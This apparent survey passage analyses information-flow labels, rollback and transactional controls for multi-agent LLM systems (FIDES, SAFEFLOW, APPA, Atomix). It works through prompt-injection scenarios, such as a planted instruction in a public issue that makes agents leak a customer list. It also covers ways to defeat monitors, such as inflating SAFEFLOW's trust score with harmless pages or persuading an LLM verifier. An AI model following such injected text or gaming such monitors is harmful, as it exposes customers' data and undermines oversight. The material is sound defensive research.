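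The files-only rollback removes the marks and the list file, so the company's data is correct, but the mail agent still has the list in its context. If the system reset every label at this point, the mail agent could write Emil's address into a message labelled (everyone, trusted), and the monitor would let the message go to anyone. The rollback would in effect have declassified and endorsed the list without authorisation.

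Restarting the mail agent removes the list from its context, so its label can safely return to (everyone, trusted). The label stays there only until the next message from the database agent. That agent's context still contains the planted instruction, so it will probably repeat its request, which brings the restriction back.

To clear all three contexts, the system has to restart every agent that received the text. This is cascading rollback, which distributed systems also use. Labels help find those agents, but an "untrusted" label doesn't identify which issue the untrusted text came from, so the system also needs a record of the messages.

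### Rule 2: a label returns only if the data is gone

A label describes what one place contains, such as a file or a context. It can return to its earlier value only if everything that place has gained since then is gone. Suppose L₀ is a context's label in the snapshot, and k₁ to kₙ are the items that survive the rollback and enter the restarted context. The correct label is then

L′ = L₀ ⊔ ℓ(k₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(kₙ)

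Recovery systems often keep such items on purpose. After a rollback, RAC adds a failure report to the agent's context. If the report quotes the attacker's address, the restarted agent becomes untrusted again. Crab gives a restored agent the saved responses to calls it had already completed, and each response needs its original label. Long-term memory, stored variables and undelivered messages can also bring the text back.

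A snapshot is a copy too. If the system took one after the tracker agent read the issue, restoring it produces an untrusted context.

DeltaBox can restore the agent's context together with the files if the program that runs the agent loop keeps its messages in memory inside the sandbox. If that program runs on another machine, restoring the sandbox does not restore the context, so for labeling purposes it is a files-only rollback, even if it recovers every process in the sandbox.

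The opposite mistake is to restart an agent and leave its files in place. Suppose the list file had survived on a drive that doesn't store labels. Although the restart cleared the mail agent's context, the agent could have opened the file and treated its contents as trusted, because the restriction on the data would have been lost.

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, avoid restarting the main agent by letting a disposable copy of it read the untrusted text.

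Clearing the label also leaves the text of the issue unchanged. Given the same request, a restarted tracker agent will read the same sentence, and the three agents may well produce the same blocked e-mail. To avoid that, the retry has to leave the issue out or handle it differently, for example by keeping its text in a variable.

### Rule 3: the commit check counts every read and uses the current policy

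Chen and colleagues describe an agent that investigates an outage. It reads logs that contain an API key (a password for software), summarises them and prepares a Slack message for the on-call engineers. Each step is reasonable on its own. A scan of the message for the key might find nothing, because a summary can derive from a secret without repeating it. A security check therefore needs the whole path from the log through the summary to the message.

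Their model lets a transaction T commit only under three conditions:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

The transaction must be valid under the constraints Cₜ, which contain the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy at time t. Its external effects E must still be pending, and the system must still be able to undo the transaction's local writes W and deletes D.

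The timing of the check matters because permissions change while agents work. Suppose a draft addressed to a billing clerk enters the queue and passes its check at eleven, and the clerk moves to another department at noon. By the time the transaction commits at one, the clerk is no longer a permitted reader. If a mail server then holds the message for another hour, the policy could change again, so the check should run at the last moment when the company still controls the message.

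Counting every read also means counting reads that came after a write. Suppose the database agent adds a note to Dana's record that says "We are working on the fault", and Dana may read the note. The agent then opens Emil's record and commits the transaction only if his account is overdue. The agent wrote the note before reading Emil's record, but if Dana knows about this condition, she learns that his account is overdue when the note appears.

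This is an implicit flow, and Denning's condition for such flows gives a rule that prevents it. For every staged write w, the system should require

L(commit) ⊑ ℓ(w)

where L(commit) is the combined label of everything the transaction has read by the time it commits, and ℓ(w) is the label that the write will have afterwards. For an outgoing message, ℓ(w) describes what its recipients may receive. In the example, L(commit) doesn't include Dana among the readers, so the note can't commit under a label that lets her read it.

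This problem arose first in databases. Schultz and Liskov (2013), in *IFDB*, list transactions among the places where a database with security labels can acquire covert channels, which are unintended paths for information. Their system, a modified version of the database PostgreSQL, matched PostgreSQL's throughput on a real web application and was about 1% slower on a standard benchmark. Label checks can therefore add little overhead inside a database. An agent would probably lose more to work blocked by label creep than to time spent on label checks.

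The rule can block harmless writes because of a later read. If the agent opens Emil's record, even for an unrelated reason, the note can't commit for Dana. The company could commit the note before the agent opens the record, but an abort later in the task would then leave the note in place.

### Rule 4: rollback does not reverse a disclosure

Hempel and colleagues count an effect as irreversible once it becomes observable outside the agent's environment. Their monitor guarantees that an effect it refuses never becomes observable, provided all effects pass through the channels it controls. Chen and colleagues likewise limit rollback to local state and don't treat a committed outside effect as recoverable. In APPA, discarding the disposable copy of the agent doesn't undo anything the copy did to outside systems.

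Rollback therefore protects the integrity half of a label better than the confidentiality half. If untrusted text replaces Dana's address, the system can restore the old address and its trusted label, although it can't undo what people did with the wrong one. But if Dana's address reaches a stranger, restoring the record doesn't remove the stranger's copy.

The label should stay the same after such a leak. Adding the stranger to the permitted readers because he already has the data would also give him access to the next version of the record. The company needs a separate incident record of who has received the data, because the label only specifies who may receive it.

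An agent can disclose information before it does anything that looks like sending, for example by searching the web for Dana's name, so the system has to decide whether to allow the search before it runs. Hempel and colleagues' monitor can hold a network request whose reply would only report success, and let the agent continue with a stand-in reply. It can't do this when the agent needs the real answer.

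An agent that uses a hosted model also sends its context to the model's provider. Hempel and colleagues treat this connection as internal and assume that the provider doesn't work with the attacker. Even so, a customer record in the context has left the company using the agent, and restarting the agent doesn't delete any copy the provider keeps.

A compensating action can disclose more information. If the company books a technician for Dana and cancels after finding that her account is overdue, the outside firm may guess why. Checking the account first would still leave an implicit flow, because the decision to book would depend on the account's status.

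The recovery log needs labels for a similar reason. To be able to undo a change, a system may log both the old and new values, so the customer list can remain in the log after the rollback removes the file. Unless the log also keeps the list's label, an agent that reads the log to diagnose the failure can obtain the list without its restrictions.

### Rule 5: aborts, retries and waits can reveal secrets

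Labels on data don't cover what people learn when two transactions conflict. *Safe Serializable Secure Scheduling* (Sheff, Magrino and colleagues, 2016) calls one such leak an abort channel and shows how to exploit it.

Many distributed databases use two-phase commit, in which a coordinator first checks whether every participant can complete the transaction, then instructs them all to commit or abort. Two transactions conflict if they use the same data and at least one of them writes it. When a participant aborts one of two conflicting transactions, the other participants in that transaction receive a message and may be able to infer what it conflicted with.

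In the paper's example, a hospital employee named Patsy sends treatment reminders to patients with HIV. For each patient, her program reads the HIV status and then reads the address only if the patient is positive. Another employee, Mallory, is allowed to change addresses but not to see anyone's HIV status. If Mallory updates an address while Patsy's program is reading it, Mallory's transaction may abort. Mallory can infer from the abort that the program was reading that address, and therefore that the patient has HIV.

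Sheff and colleagues ran this attack for 90 minutes on Fabric, a research system that enforces information-flow labels. Mallory learned about a positive status roughly every 20 seconds. In this artificial setup, Patsy's program read the same positive patient's address about once a second, and the team simulated a 100-millisecond network delay and tuned both programs to collide. The experiment shows that the channel works, but the rate depends heavily on these choices.

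The remedy was to make Patsy's program read every patient's address before checking the HIV status. The program then caused the same conflicts whether or not a patient had HIV, so the aborts Mallory still received no longer depended on that secret.

Agents can create the same leak. Suppose a contractor's agent is allowed to correct customers' addresses but not to see who owes money, and the database agent opens a customer's address only when the account is overdue. Under Atomix, the contractor's agent may have to wait if the database agent started earlier and is still working on the same customer, and that wait indicates that the account is overdue. These collisions could be more common than in the hospital test because an agent often keeps a transaction open through several slow model calls.

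An attacker could also create conflicts on purpose. Planted text might tell the database agent to open a harmless record only if Dana's account is overdue, while an accomplice keeps editing that record and watches for aborts. Each attempt reveals at most one bit, but the agent makes only lookups, which a lenient policy would allow.

The commit check in Rule 3 doesn't stop this, because each transaction can pass its own check and still conflict with the other. Sheff and colleagues note that IFDB doesn't account for abort channels.

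Locks have a related problem. Even after the fix, Patsy's program holds its lock on the address while it reads the HIV status and, for a positive patient, prints the address. Mallory's update must wait for the program to release the lock, so a secret step comes before a public one and can delay it. Sheff and colleagues address only what people learn from the messages and their order, and leave timing to other defences.

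Aborts also affect integrity. A participant with no authority over a sale could abort it repeatedly so that a competitor's order goes first. Retrying the sale until it succeeds doesn't remove the participant's influence over the sequence.

### What scheduling can and cannot hide

Databases usually aim for serializability, which means the result is the same as if the transactions had run one at a time. Sheff and colleagues proved that no protocol can guarantee this for every set of transactions without leaking information, even if each transaction is secure by itself.

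The proof uses two competing cloud providers, Alice and Bob. Two customers, Carol and Dave, each want to stop a job on Alice's cloud and start one on Bob's as a single transaction. Alice and Bob must record the two transactions in the same order, but neither provider may learn about the other's business.

Suppose Carol's message has reached Alice and Dave's has reached Bob, while the other two messages are still on the way. Alice has to be able to proceed in case Carol is the only customer, so she puts Carol first. Bob puts Dave first for the same reason. They could avoid the contradiction only by telling each other which messages have arrived, but they must keep that private.

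The proof assumes that the parties can't bring in a trusted outsider to choose the order, and it leaves open whether some unknown cryptographic method could help. Inside one company, a coordinating program like the one in Atomix can be that trusted party. The result matters more when agents from different companies share a transaction and no company wants another to see its activity.

Many transactions can still run safely. The team proved that a transaction can do so if its steps have a single order in which information may flow from each step to all later ones, so that public data comes before secret data. Their staged commit protocol is somewhat less restrictive. It divides a transaction into stages according to who may learn about an abort. Each stage runs the first phase of two-phase commit and then waits, and the whole transaction commits after the last stage is ready.

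The protocol doesn't let a later stage's failure roll back an earlier stage. If it did, people allowed to see only the early data would learn something about the secret data that caused the failure. Instead, the protocol repeats the later stage until that stage succeeds.

This conflicts with what the support manager wants from rollback. Suppose the agents mark a customer as notified, and a later step reads a legal file that support staff aren't allowed to see. If the file leads the monitor to block the notification e-mail, undoing the mark would reveal something about the file to support staff, but keeping it would leave a false record. Repeating the step won't help while the policy forbids the message, so the company has to accept the leak or the false record unless it hides the mark from support staff until the e-mail has gone out. In that case, they wouldn't know that an update is on its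 way.

Many rollbacks don't force this choice. People learn nothing new from an abort if they are already allowed to read whatever caused it. In the traced example, support staff are allowed to read both the customer records and the issue, so they can safely see that the e-mail failed and that the system removed the marks.

The changes to Fabric required the team to alter 113 of 350 lines in the hospital program and 50 of 352 in a blog program. The hospital program's average transaction time rose from 6.38 to 9.17 milliseconds, measured on one machine without real network delays. The compiler's fixed order ruled out an online shop, because the shop's transaction combined stock data and bank data that different parties could access, and neither was allowed to come first.

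Fabric's compiler can make such checks before a program runs. It tracks the label of the conditions that lead to each step, much as SPA's checker does, and rejects a step if people who could see a conflict there aren't allowed to know about those conditions. SPA could probably apply the same test to a finished plan, but checking is harder when an agent decides step by step, because there is no finished plan to examine.

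For such an agent, a system could always abort the transaction with the more restrictive label when two conflict. Mallory would then never see an abort caused by Patsy, but frequent address changes could keep Patsy's program from ever finishing. Sheff and colleagues had a similar problem in their attack and had to slow Mallory down so that Patsy's transactions could complete.

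## SAFEFLOW: trust levels, logs and locks in one protocol

A system that follows the five rules for labels under rollback needs labels, transactions and a way to coordinate agents that share data. SAFEFLOW, a protocol from June 2025, was an early attempt to give language-model agents all three.

The protocol divides an agent system into three parties. The user sets the task and receives the result. The decider is the model that plans and requests tool calls. The environment is everything the decider consults or changes, such as tools, databases and websites. A fourth component, the verifier, is another language model that decides when information may pass between parties whose trust levels would otherwise block it.

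### One number per entity and per message

SAFEFLOW gives every entity and every item of information a single whole-number level, written SF. Level 0 is the most trusted and most sensitive, and higher levels are less trusted and less sensitive. SAFEFLOW argues that tracking integrity, confidentiality and availability separately, instead of using one number, would slow agents down and make them stop too often to ask a person.

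An item starts with the level of the entity it came from. When item I reaches entity X, the protocol compares their levels:

| Comparison | What X may do with the item |
|---|---|
| SF(I) = SF(X) | Read it and act on it |
| SF(I) > SF(X) | Read it, but not act on it until the verifier upgrades it |
| SF(I) < SF(X) | Nothing, because X can't see it until the verifier downgrades it |

Upgrading an item lowers its level number, and downgrading raises it. In the SAFEFLOW experiments, the user and the environment started at level 3, the decider at 2 and the verifier at 0.

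Suppose the support manager's system used those levels. The manager's request arrives at level 3, so the decider can read it but can't act on it until the verifier upgrades it. The decider's call to the issue tracker has level 2, so the environment can't see it until the verifier downgrades it. The issues come back at level 3 and need an upgrade, and the final answer to the manager needs a downgrade. If the decider uses every result, the verifier makes 2n + 2 decisions in a task with n tool calls. Reading the issues, then looking up, marking and e-mailing each of two customers, takes seven calls, so the verifier makes sixteen decisions. If it had a 1% chance of error on each decision, independently of the others, it would make at least one error in about a seventh of such runs.

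The manager's request and the attacker's issue also reach the decider with the same trust level. FIDES depends on distinguishing them, because it labels the context trusted until outside text arrives. SAFEFLOW's starting levels don't distinguish them, so the verifier has to do so by reading them.

### What a single number loses

A single number often can't represent both how secret data is and how trusted it is. The list of customers' details that the agents compiled under the influence of the public issue is secret and untrusted, so it needs a low number to keep it from outsiders and a high number to stop an agent from acting on it. A notice on the company's own website is public and trusted, so it needs a high number to let outsiders read it and a low number to let an agent act on it. FIDES avoids this conflict because its labels track confidentiality and integrity separately, as Girrens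 and Wang note.

Oddly, under the third rule in the table, a decider at level 2 cannot read instructions from the company's security officer if she has level 1, because she is more trusted than the decider. The verifier has to make her instructions less trusted before the decider can read them.

A single number can't keep two customers' records from each other either. Dana may read her record r but not Emil's record s, and Emil may read s but not r. An entity can see an item only if the item's level is at least as high as its own, so the levels would have to satisfy

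SF(Dana) ≤ SF(r) < SF(Emil) ≤ SF(s) < SF(Dana)

which is impossible. A label with a set of readers handles this case easily. In SAFEFLOW, the verifier could still refuse to show Emil's record to Dana, but the protection would then come from its judgement and not from the levels.

The rule for new information also has a gap, because it bases the trust level only on the sender. If the decider reads the public issue at level 3 and writes a summary, the summary starts at the decider's level, 2. A second agent at level 2 may then act on it without a check. Under Denning's rule for combining labels, the summary would have stayed untrusted.

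SAFEFLOW forbids the decider from acting on the issue before an upgrade. This rule is easy to enforce in an ordinary program, where reading a value and using it are separate steps. It is hard to guarantee with a language model, because any text in the model's context can influence whatever it writes next. FIDES avoids the problem by restricting the whole context or by keeping the text out of it.

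### A language model as gatekeeper

Before upgrading an item, the verifier examines its content, its source and receiver, the user's original task and the task's complete log. It checks five conditions:

- The content is not malicious.
- The task needs it.
- It contains no sensitive personal data.
- The log shows that it came from the stated source in the course of the task.
- Its current level matches its source and is higher than the receiver's.

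If all five conditions hold, the item gets the receiver's level. Otherwise the verifier stops the task and records the reason. For a downgrade, the verifier must also cut the item to the smallest part the receiver needs. According to SAFEFLOW, the same conditions apply to downgrades. But in a downgrade the item's level is by definition lower than the receiver's, so the last condition presumably reverses.

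The verifier grants upgrades (endorsements) and downgrades (declassifications) without asking a person. This saves the support manager many interruptions, but it breaks the principle that untrusted text shouldn't influence a decision to declassify, because the verifier reads such text when deciding.

The planted sentence in the support example might well pass. It describes a routine company practice, contains no personal data, appears relevant to the affected customers and came from the tracker. The customers' own records would fail a strict reading of the privacy condition, since they contain names and addresses. The task would then stop before the attack did any harm, but so would every legitimate task that uses a customer record. If the verifier applies the condition loosely enough to allow those tasks, it has to recognise the attack later, when the decider tries to send the list outside.

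An attacker can also write text meant to persuade the verifier. SAFEFLOW's team didn't report any tests of attacks aimed at it.

Even without an attacker, a model's security decisions can vary between runs. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, had a model write access policies for the same functions several times with deliberate randomness turned off. The policies' average similarity was only 0.76, where 1 means identical, and their similarity in meaning was 0.60. The verifier's decisions may vary less, because answering yes or no leaves less room for variation than writing a policy.

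Their own system, CSAgent, has a model draft the policies while developers are building the application. People can review and correct these policies, and ordinary code enforces them when the agent runs. CSAgent still uses a model at run time to work out what the user wants. In the team's tests, it blocked over 99% of attacks and reduced utility by about 9%.

### How an entity gains or loses trust

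The verifier can also change the level of an entity, which affects everything the entity may see from then on. SAFEFLOW treats each of the entity's recent operations as a success or a violation and estimates the chance that the entity will behave well:

P = α / (α + β)

Both α and β start at 1. Over the last 100 operations, each success adds a weight w to α and each violation adds a weight w to β. The weight depends on the information involved,

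w(SF(I)) = c · e^(−k · SF(I))

where c and k are positive constants, so operations on sensitive data count for more. If P exceeds a threshold, for which the team suggests 0.98, the verifier may lower the entity's number by one. A larger promotion requires a longer history, such as 150 or 200 operations.

With every weight set to 1, the results are as follows:

| Recent operations | P | Above 0.98? |
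|---|---|---|
| 48 clean | 49/50 = 0.9800 | No |
| 49 clean | 50/51 ≈ 0.9804 | Yes |
| 99 clean, 1 violation | 100/102 ≈ 0.9804 | Yes |
| 98 clean, 2 violations | 99/102 ≈ 0.9706 | No |

The formula doesn't require the window of 100 to be full, so an entity can qualify after 49 clean operations. The number needed depends heavily on the constants. If every operation has the same weight of 0.48 or less, even 100 clean operations are too few for a promotion. The team's experimental settings include the starting values and the window but not the constants c or k.

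If the environment is promoted from level 3 to level 2, it has the same level as the decider, so the decider may act on whatever the environment returns without an upgrade by the verifier. Someone who controls a website could serve 49 harmless pages and put a malicious instruction in the fiftieth. If the system keeps one score for the whole environment, as the single starting level suggests, the attacker doesn't need to serve the harmless pages, because other people's websites will have already improved the score. An attack that the verifier misses also counts as a clean operation and improves the score.

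Penalties are immediate. An entity that mishandles an item moves to the level just above that item's:

SF(X) := SF(I) + 1

This penalty is meant to keep the entity away from information it has misused, but it interacts badly with the rule that equal levels mean trust. If the decider mishandles an item at level 2, it moves to level 3. It can no longer see level-2 items, but it now has the same level as the environment, so it may act on any web page without first getting an upgrade, which was the check it most needed. A rule that kept trust separate from secrecy could remove the decider's access to secrets without increasing its trust in outside text.

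The penalty may not last either. An entity with one violation among 100 equally weighted operations still scores above 0.98, so it already qualifies for promotion again.

### The log and the dependency graph

SAFEFLOW's log is modeled on database logs. Before an entity performs an operation, the system writes an entry with a unique number, a timestamp, the user's original task, a description of the operation and the status "incomplete". A monitor checks whether the operation is a sensible step in the task. When the operation succeeds, the status changes to "complete". A separate entry for each item of information records its source, intended receiver, original trust level and any changes the verifier made.

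Every entry includes the original task, which gives the monitor a fixed reference for comparison. In one SAFEFLOW example, a user asks for the cheapest Pixel tablet, and a pop-up on the shop's page offers 90% off in exchange for the user's social security number. The decider may treat this as a good way to pay less. The monitor can check whether giving away the number is part of buying a tablet, but this is again a judgement about meaning, which comparing trust levels can't settle.

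After a crash, SAFEFLOW resumes by repeating only the operations still marked "incomplete". This works for file writes that can be repeated without harm, but an e-mail sent just before the crash may still be marked "incomplete" and go out twice. The mail service could use the entry's unique number to recognise the repeat, but SAFEFLOW's recovery procedure doesn't pass the number on.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this kind of failure on their imitation of SAFEFLOW's transactional half, which combines a lock, a log and rollback. On the retail tasks, they made 10% of calls fail after the tool had acted but before it returned. The imitation completed 33% of tasks cleanly, compared with 63% for Atomix. When the only faults were duplicated calls, the imitation completed 57% cleanly and Atomix 67%.

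The imitation did better in other environments. On WebArena, where agents use copies of real websites, it completed 65% of tasks cleanly with 10% of calls failing, and Atomix completed 73%. On OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer, the imitation completed 55% and Atomix 63%. The experiments used only ten different tasks on WebArena and seven on OSWorld, so they are weak evidence of a real difference from the retail results. But they suggest that a log with rollback can be useful when an agent works mainly through a screen.

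To handle failures that affect several agents, SAFEFLOW keeps a graph of dependencies between operations. If the tracker agent's work fails, the system uses the graph to find the affected database and mail agents and instructs them to stop, retry or replan. It then either rolls back the affected part or substitutes another step, so agents on unrelated tasks can continue. This addresses the cascading rollback problem, provided the graph contains every dependency.

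The protocol is much less specific about how to roll back an operation. It doesn't sort effects into reversible, compensable and irreversible ones, pair actions with compensations, or hold e-mails until the task commits. If the database agent has booked a technician, the graph can show that the booking depended on the failed work, but SAFEFLOW doesn't state how to cancel it. It also doesn't specify what happens to an upgrade that the verifier granted during the abandoned work, although the log contains the item's original level.

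In the Atomix experiment, the imitation of SAFEFLOW leaked no messages only because Mohammadi and colleagues had written extra code to connect the e-mail tool to the rollback mechanism. With the default connection, which covered only the database, messages went out from every plan that the system later discarded.

### One lock and a scheduler

Before changing a shared document or table, an agent must acquire what SAFEFLOW calls a global mutex, a lock that only one agent can hold at a time. Other agents that want it keep checking until it is free. If there is only one lock, two agents can't each hold something the other needs, which is the usual cause of deadlock. But an agent that hangs while holding the lock blocks every other agent that needs it.

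When several agents request the lock, a scheduler decides which goes first based on how urgent each operation is, how long it is likely to take and whether the operations affect related content. In SAFEFLOW's example, one agent transcribes speech into a document while another corrects the grammar. If the grammar agent locks the document to rework a long paragraph, the transcription agent may lose words, so the scheduler gives priority to the short, urgent writes.

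SAFEFLOW requires the lock only for changes, which leaves the same gap between reading and writing as the per-call locks in the Atomix experiments. When Mohammadi and colleagues tested conflicts, faults and messages together, the SAFEFLOW imitation finished cleanly in 70% of runs at the lower fault rate and 24% at the higher, compared with 84% and 65% for Atomix.

Holding the lock from the first read to the last write would prevent such conflicts, but other agents would have to wait. When Mohammadi and colleagues gave Atomix one global order for all resources instead of a separate order for each, the average wait per task was 564 milliseconds with 16 agents and 2,369 milliseconds with 64. With separate orders there was no wait. SAFEFLOW's scheduler might reduce the harm by running urgent work first, but it can't let two agents with unrelated tasks hold the same lock at once.

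### Results on the team's own benchmark

The team built SAFEFLOWBENCH to evaluate the protocol. Its first part has 332 scenarios in which an agent that reads text and images meets a trap on a web page, in an app or in the operating system. The traps include fake buttons, forged prices, misleading pop-ups and instructions hidden in the desktop wallpaper. The second part has 25 scenarios in which two to five agents compete for shared data, such as a patient's record or a task queue.

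Ten models served as the decider, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was always the verifier. The table shows five of the ten. With SAFEFLOW, no model took an unsafe action in any threat scenario.

| Decider | Unsafe actions, without | Correct completions, without | Correct completions, with | Concurrency scenarios solved, without | Concurrency scenarios solved, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 30.7% | 99.4% | 1 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
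| o4-mini | 56.3% | 31.0% | 97.6% | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 22.0% | 99.1% | 5 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 68.4% | 6.3% | 92.2% | 0 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| GLM-4V-Plus | 78.9% | 4.8% | 94.6% | 0 of 25 | 15 of 25 |

Across all ten models, the rate of unsafe actions fell from between 56.3% and 78.9% to zero. The drop is too large to be chance, but its cause is harder to determine. Gemini 2.5 Flash acted unsafely in more than two thirds of the scenarios when it was the only decider, yet apparently missed nothing in 3,320 runs as the verifier. A big improvement is plausible, because judging a single item against a list of conditions is probably easier than noticing a trap in the middle of a task. A perfect score is more surprising, and it raises the question of how closely the traps match the conditions on the list.

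The rise in correct completions, such as GLM-4V-Plus's from 4.8% to 94.6%, also needs explaining. SAFEFLOW stops the task when an item fails verification, but blocking a bad action doesn't make the model choose a good one. The results have only three categories (correct, unsafe and unrelated), with none for tasks that the verifier stopped. Either the verifier removed the traps well enough for weak models to finish the work, or some stopped tasks counted as correct, in which case the scores overstate how much work a user could expect the system to finish.

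The reporting also has smaller problems. The paper's text gives 94.0% as the lowest rate of correct completion with SAFEFLOW, but two models in its table score below that. One model's three percentages without SAFEFLOW add up to 103.

The concurrency results compare SAFEFLOW with agents that had no such coordination. Almost any working lock should help under those conditions, so the comparison doesn't show whether the scheduler adds anything beyond a working lock. GLM-4V-Plus solved the only five-agent scenario but failed three of the five two-agent scenarios, so the number of agents seems to be a poor guide to difficulty here.

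### Refusing harmful users

The third test uses *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that the SAFEFLOW team didn't build. It contains 110 harmful tasks, such as ordering a forged passport, and expands them to 440 by varying the detail and adding hints. An agent gets partial credit for each step it carries out, and the harm score is the average. The 14 models tested had harm scores between 3.1% and 82.2% without SAFEFLOW, and all scored 0% with it.

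In AgentHarm, the harmful request comes from the user, not from text planted in a web page or file. A request for a forged passport has the same source as an honest request to replace a lost one, so labels that record sources can't distinguish them. The refusals must come from a component that judges the request's content, most likely the verifier, which has to upgrade the user's request before the decider may act on it. This content filtering is useful, but refusals that depend on it are weak evidence for information-flow control.

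The result provides no evidence about rollback either. AgentHarm's tools are simulations without side effects, so a failed task leaves nothing to undo.

An agent that refused every request would also score 0%. To detect this, Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote a harmless version of each task, including one about reporting a lost passport to a consulate. SAFEFLOW's team states that agents kept working in harmless settings, but the table they cite for this contains only harm scores. The omission matters because *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) found that every defence it tested on AgentHarm substantially increased refusals of harmless tasks. It proposes a combined score,

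HS = 2B(1 − H) / (B + 1 − H)

where H is the harm score and B is the score on harmless tasks. With H at zero, an agent that completes half of the harmless work gets 0.67, and one that refuses everything gets 0. SAFEFLOW's combined score could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

It is also unclear which tasks the team ran. They report refusals on all 440 tasks, but Andriushchenko and colleagues withheld 132 of these as a private test set, leaving 308 for other researchers.

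### Which part did the work

All three sets of results compare a model on its own with the same model inside the complete protocol. The team doesn't report an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time. The most informative ablation would keep Gemini 2.5 Flash as a filter and remove the levels. If unsafe actions stayed at zero, the levels would have contributed little to the result. Removing the trust score, the scheduler or the log would show whether each one affects the outcome. The team concedes that the checks may slow each step but doesn't report running times or costs, which could be considerable with two verifier decisions for every tool call.

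The team describes SAFEFLOW and its benchmark as publicly available. No independent replication seems to exist, and Hempel and colleagues still cited SAFEFLOW as a preprint in October 2026. Mohammadi and colleagues call it the closest comparison to Atomix on safety, but they tested their own imitation of it, without the labels. Their results therefore apply to the log and the locks, while all the evidence for the verifier and the trust levels still comes from the team that designed them.

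## Isolated branches that absorb untrusted data

SAFEFLOW stops a task when its verifier rejects an item. FIDES leaves an agent restricted for the rest of its run once it has read the public issue. Kravchenko and colleagues designed APPA (Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra, July 2026) so that an agent can continue after a block. Its monitor reports which steps would lift the block. An agent can also avoid some restrictions by starting a temporary copy of itself, called a child, to read the risky text.

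### Checking the label a call would produce

The team's benchmark includes a tool called `share_legal_packet`, which reads a confidential finance ledger and e-mails it to an outside lawyer in a single call. When the agent requests this call, it hasn't read anything secret, so its context has the label (everyone, trusted). A monitor that checks only this label would allow the call, because the ledger's restriction would be added to the context's label only after the ledger had been sent.

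APPA therefore needs a declaration, written in advance, of the label that each tool's result will add. If L is the context's label and d(f) is the declared contribution of tool f, the monitor checks the policy against

L′ = L ⊔ d(f)

If only finance staff may read the ledger, this gives

(everyone, trusted) ⊔ ({finance}, trusted) = ({finance}, trusted)

The lawyer isn't a permitted reader, so the monitor blocks the call before the tool opens the ledger.

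If a call satisfies the policy but would make the context more restricted, the agent has to accept the restriction explicitly before the call runs. In the AgentDojo task where FIDES unnecessarily listed all the Slack channels, this step would at least have warned the model that the listing would restrict its context.

The monitor runs a second check on the actual result before it enters the context, because a tool may return something other than what its developer declared. If a lookup of public phone numbers returns a salary, the monitor can still keep the salary out of the context. But the tool has already run by then, and the monitor can't recall anything the tool sent out during the call, so protection against leaks depends on the declaration being correct.

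### Tools that nobody has labeled

A company with a hundred tools is unlikely to label them all before it starts using agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announces an experimental version of FIDES for Microsoft Agent Framework and acknowledges that it treats an unlabeled tool's output as trusted and public. Forgetting to label a tool therefore removes the protection without warning.

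APPA records the output's label as unknown. The context's label then consists of the restrictions established so far and a list of sources whose labels are missing. The agent can keep summarising and combining the data. The monitor assigns a missing label only when a later call depends on it, such as when the call requires knowing whether Dana may read the result. To assign the label, the monitor runs a registered function called a cast. Each cast has a declared limit on how permissive a label it can assign, and if no cast applies, the monitor blocks the call.

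Kravchenko's team proved that a cast can never relax a restriction that the monitor has already established. They also proved that any call that passes this way would have passed with complete labels, assuming every cast returns a label at least as strict as the correct one. That assumption is strong if the cast is a classifier guessing from the text.

### Four ways past a block

APPA logs the effects of completed calls, and a policy can allow a call only if a certain effect has happened, or only if it hasn't. If a required effect is missing, the agent can unblock the call by doing the step that produces it. Requiring that an effect hasn't happened is less reliable, because the log includes only calls that reported success. For example, if a policy allows one release announcement and the mail tool times out after sending it, the policy would still allow a second.

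A call may also need an exception, which APPA calls a ruling. A fixed rule, a person or another model examines the exact call, including its final arguments, and approves or rejects it. The monitor describes the call to whoever or whatever issues the ruling, so a manipulated agent can't misrepresent it. Approval and execution form one step, which prevents the agent from changing the recipient in between. The ruling applies only to that call and leaves the context's label unchanged. Endorsement in Prudentia is broader, because accepting one e-mail as trusted can permit ten later actions. An attacker might still persuade a model that issues rulings, but the model can approve only the kinds of exception its registered mandate covers.

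The third route is a registered transformation, ordinary code that turns restricted data into a version with a less restrictive label. In one benchmark task, the agent must publish an employee's HR card in the company directory, which requires removing the private fields first. The developer declares which labels the code accepts and produces, and the code becomes part of the trusted computing base.

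The fourth route, a child branch, works only if the agent starts the child before reading the risky text itself, because a child inherits any restrictions its parent already has.

### What further reading cannot clear

A blocked agent may try more lookups in the hope that one of them helps. The team's theorem on recovery identifies blocks that more lookups can't clear. Because of label creep, further reading can only remove permitted readers or lower the trust level, so it can't satisfy an unmet requirement about recipients or minimum trust. The agent instead needs a ruling, a transformation or, where a label is merely missing, a cast.

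The result applies to requirements that become harder to meet as the label tightens. A tool might instead require that nobody outside finance can read its input, and then opening a finance record would help. Requirements about the log are also different. The agent can add a missing entry by completing the action, but it can't remove an entry that should not be there, because the log only grows. Only a ruling with authority to waive that particular rule can then allow the agent to proceed.

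The monitor's search for a way out always ends, because there are finitely many readers, trust levels and loggable effects, and each step that changes anything must tighten the label or add to the log. The search finds a way out if the registered rules allow one. If it finds none, one may still become available later, because the search doesn't cover changes such as somebody giving the recipient access to a folder or renewing an expired password.

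### From the start of a branch to its end

The program that runs the agent loop creates the child and gives it a copy of the conversation so far, along with the parent's current label. Copying the text without its label would declassify it without authorisation, as would resetting the labels after a files-only rollback. Because the child starts with the same text as the parent, the model's server can reuse its earlier computation on that text.

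From then on, the monitor keeps separate labels for the parent and the child. When the child reads a public issue, its context becomes untrusted and the parent's stays as it was. The parent can keep working while the child runs, but it doesn't see the child's messages or tool results.

If the parent abandons the child, nothing from the child's context reaches the parent, and the parent's label doesn't change. If the child returns an ordinary value v, the label comes with it:

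L′(parent) = L(parent) ⊔ ℓ(v)

This leaves the parent's label unchanged only when ℓ(v) ⊑ L(parent). A free-text summary of the issue would be untrusted, so the parent has to either reject the summary or accept the restriction, which defeats the purpose of the branch.

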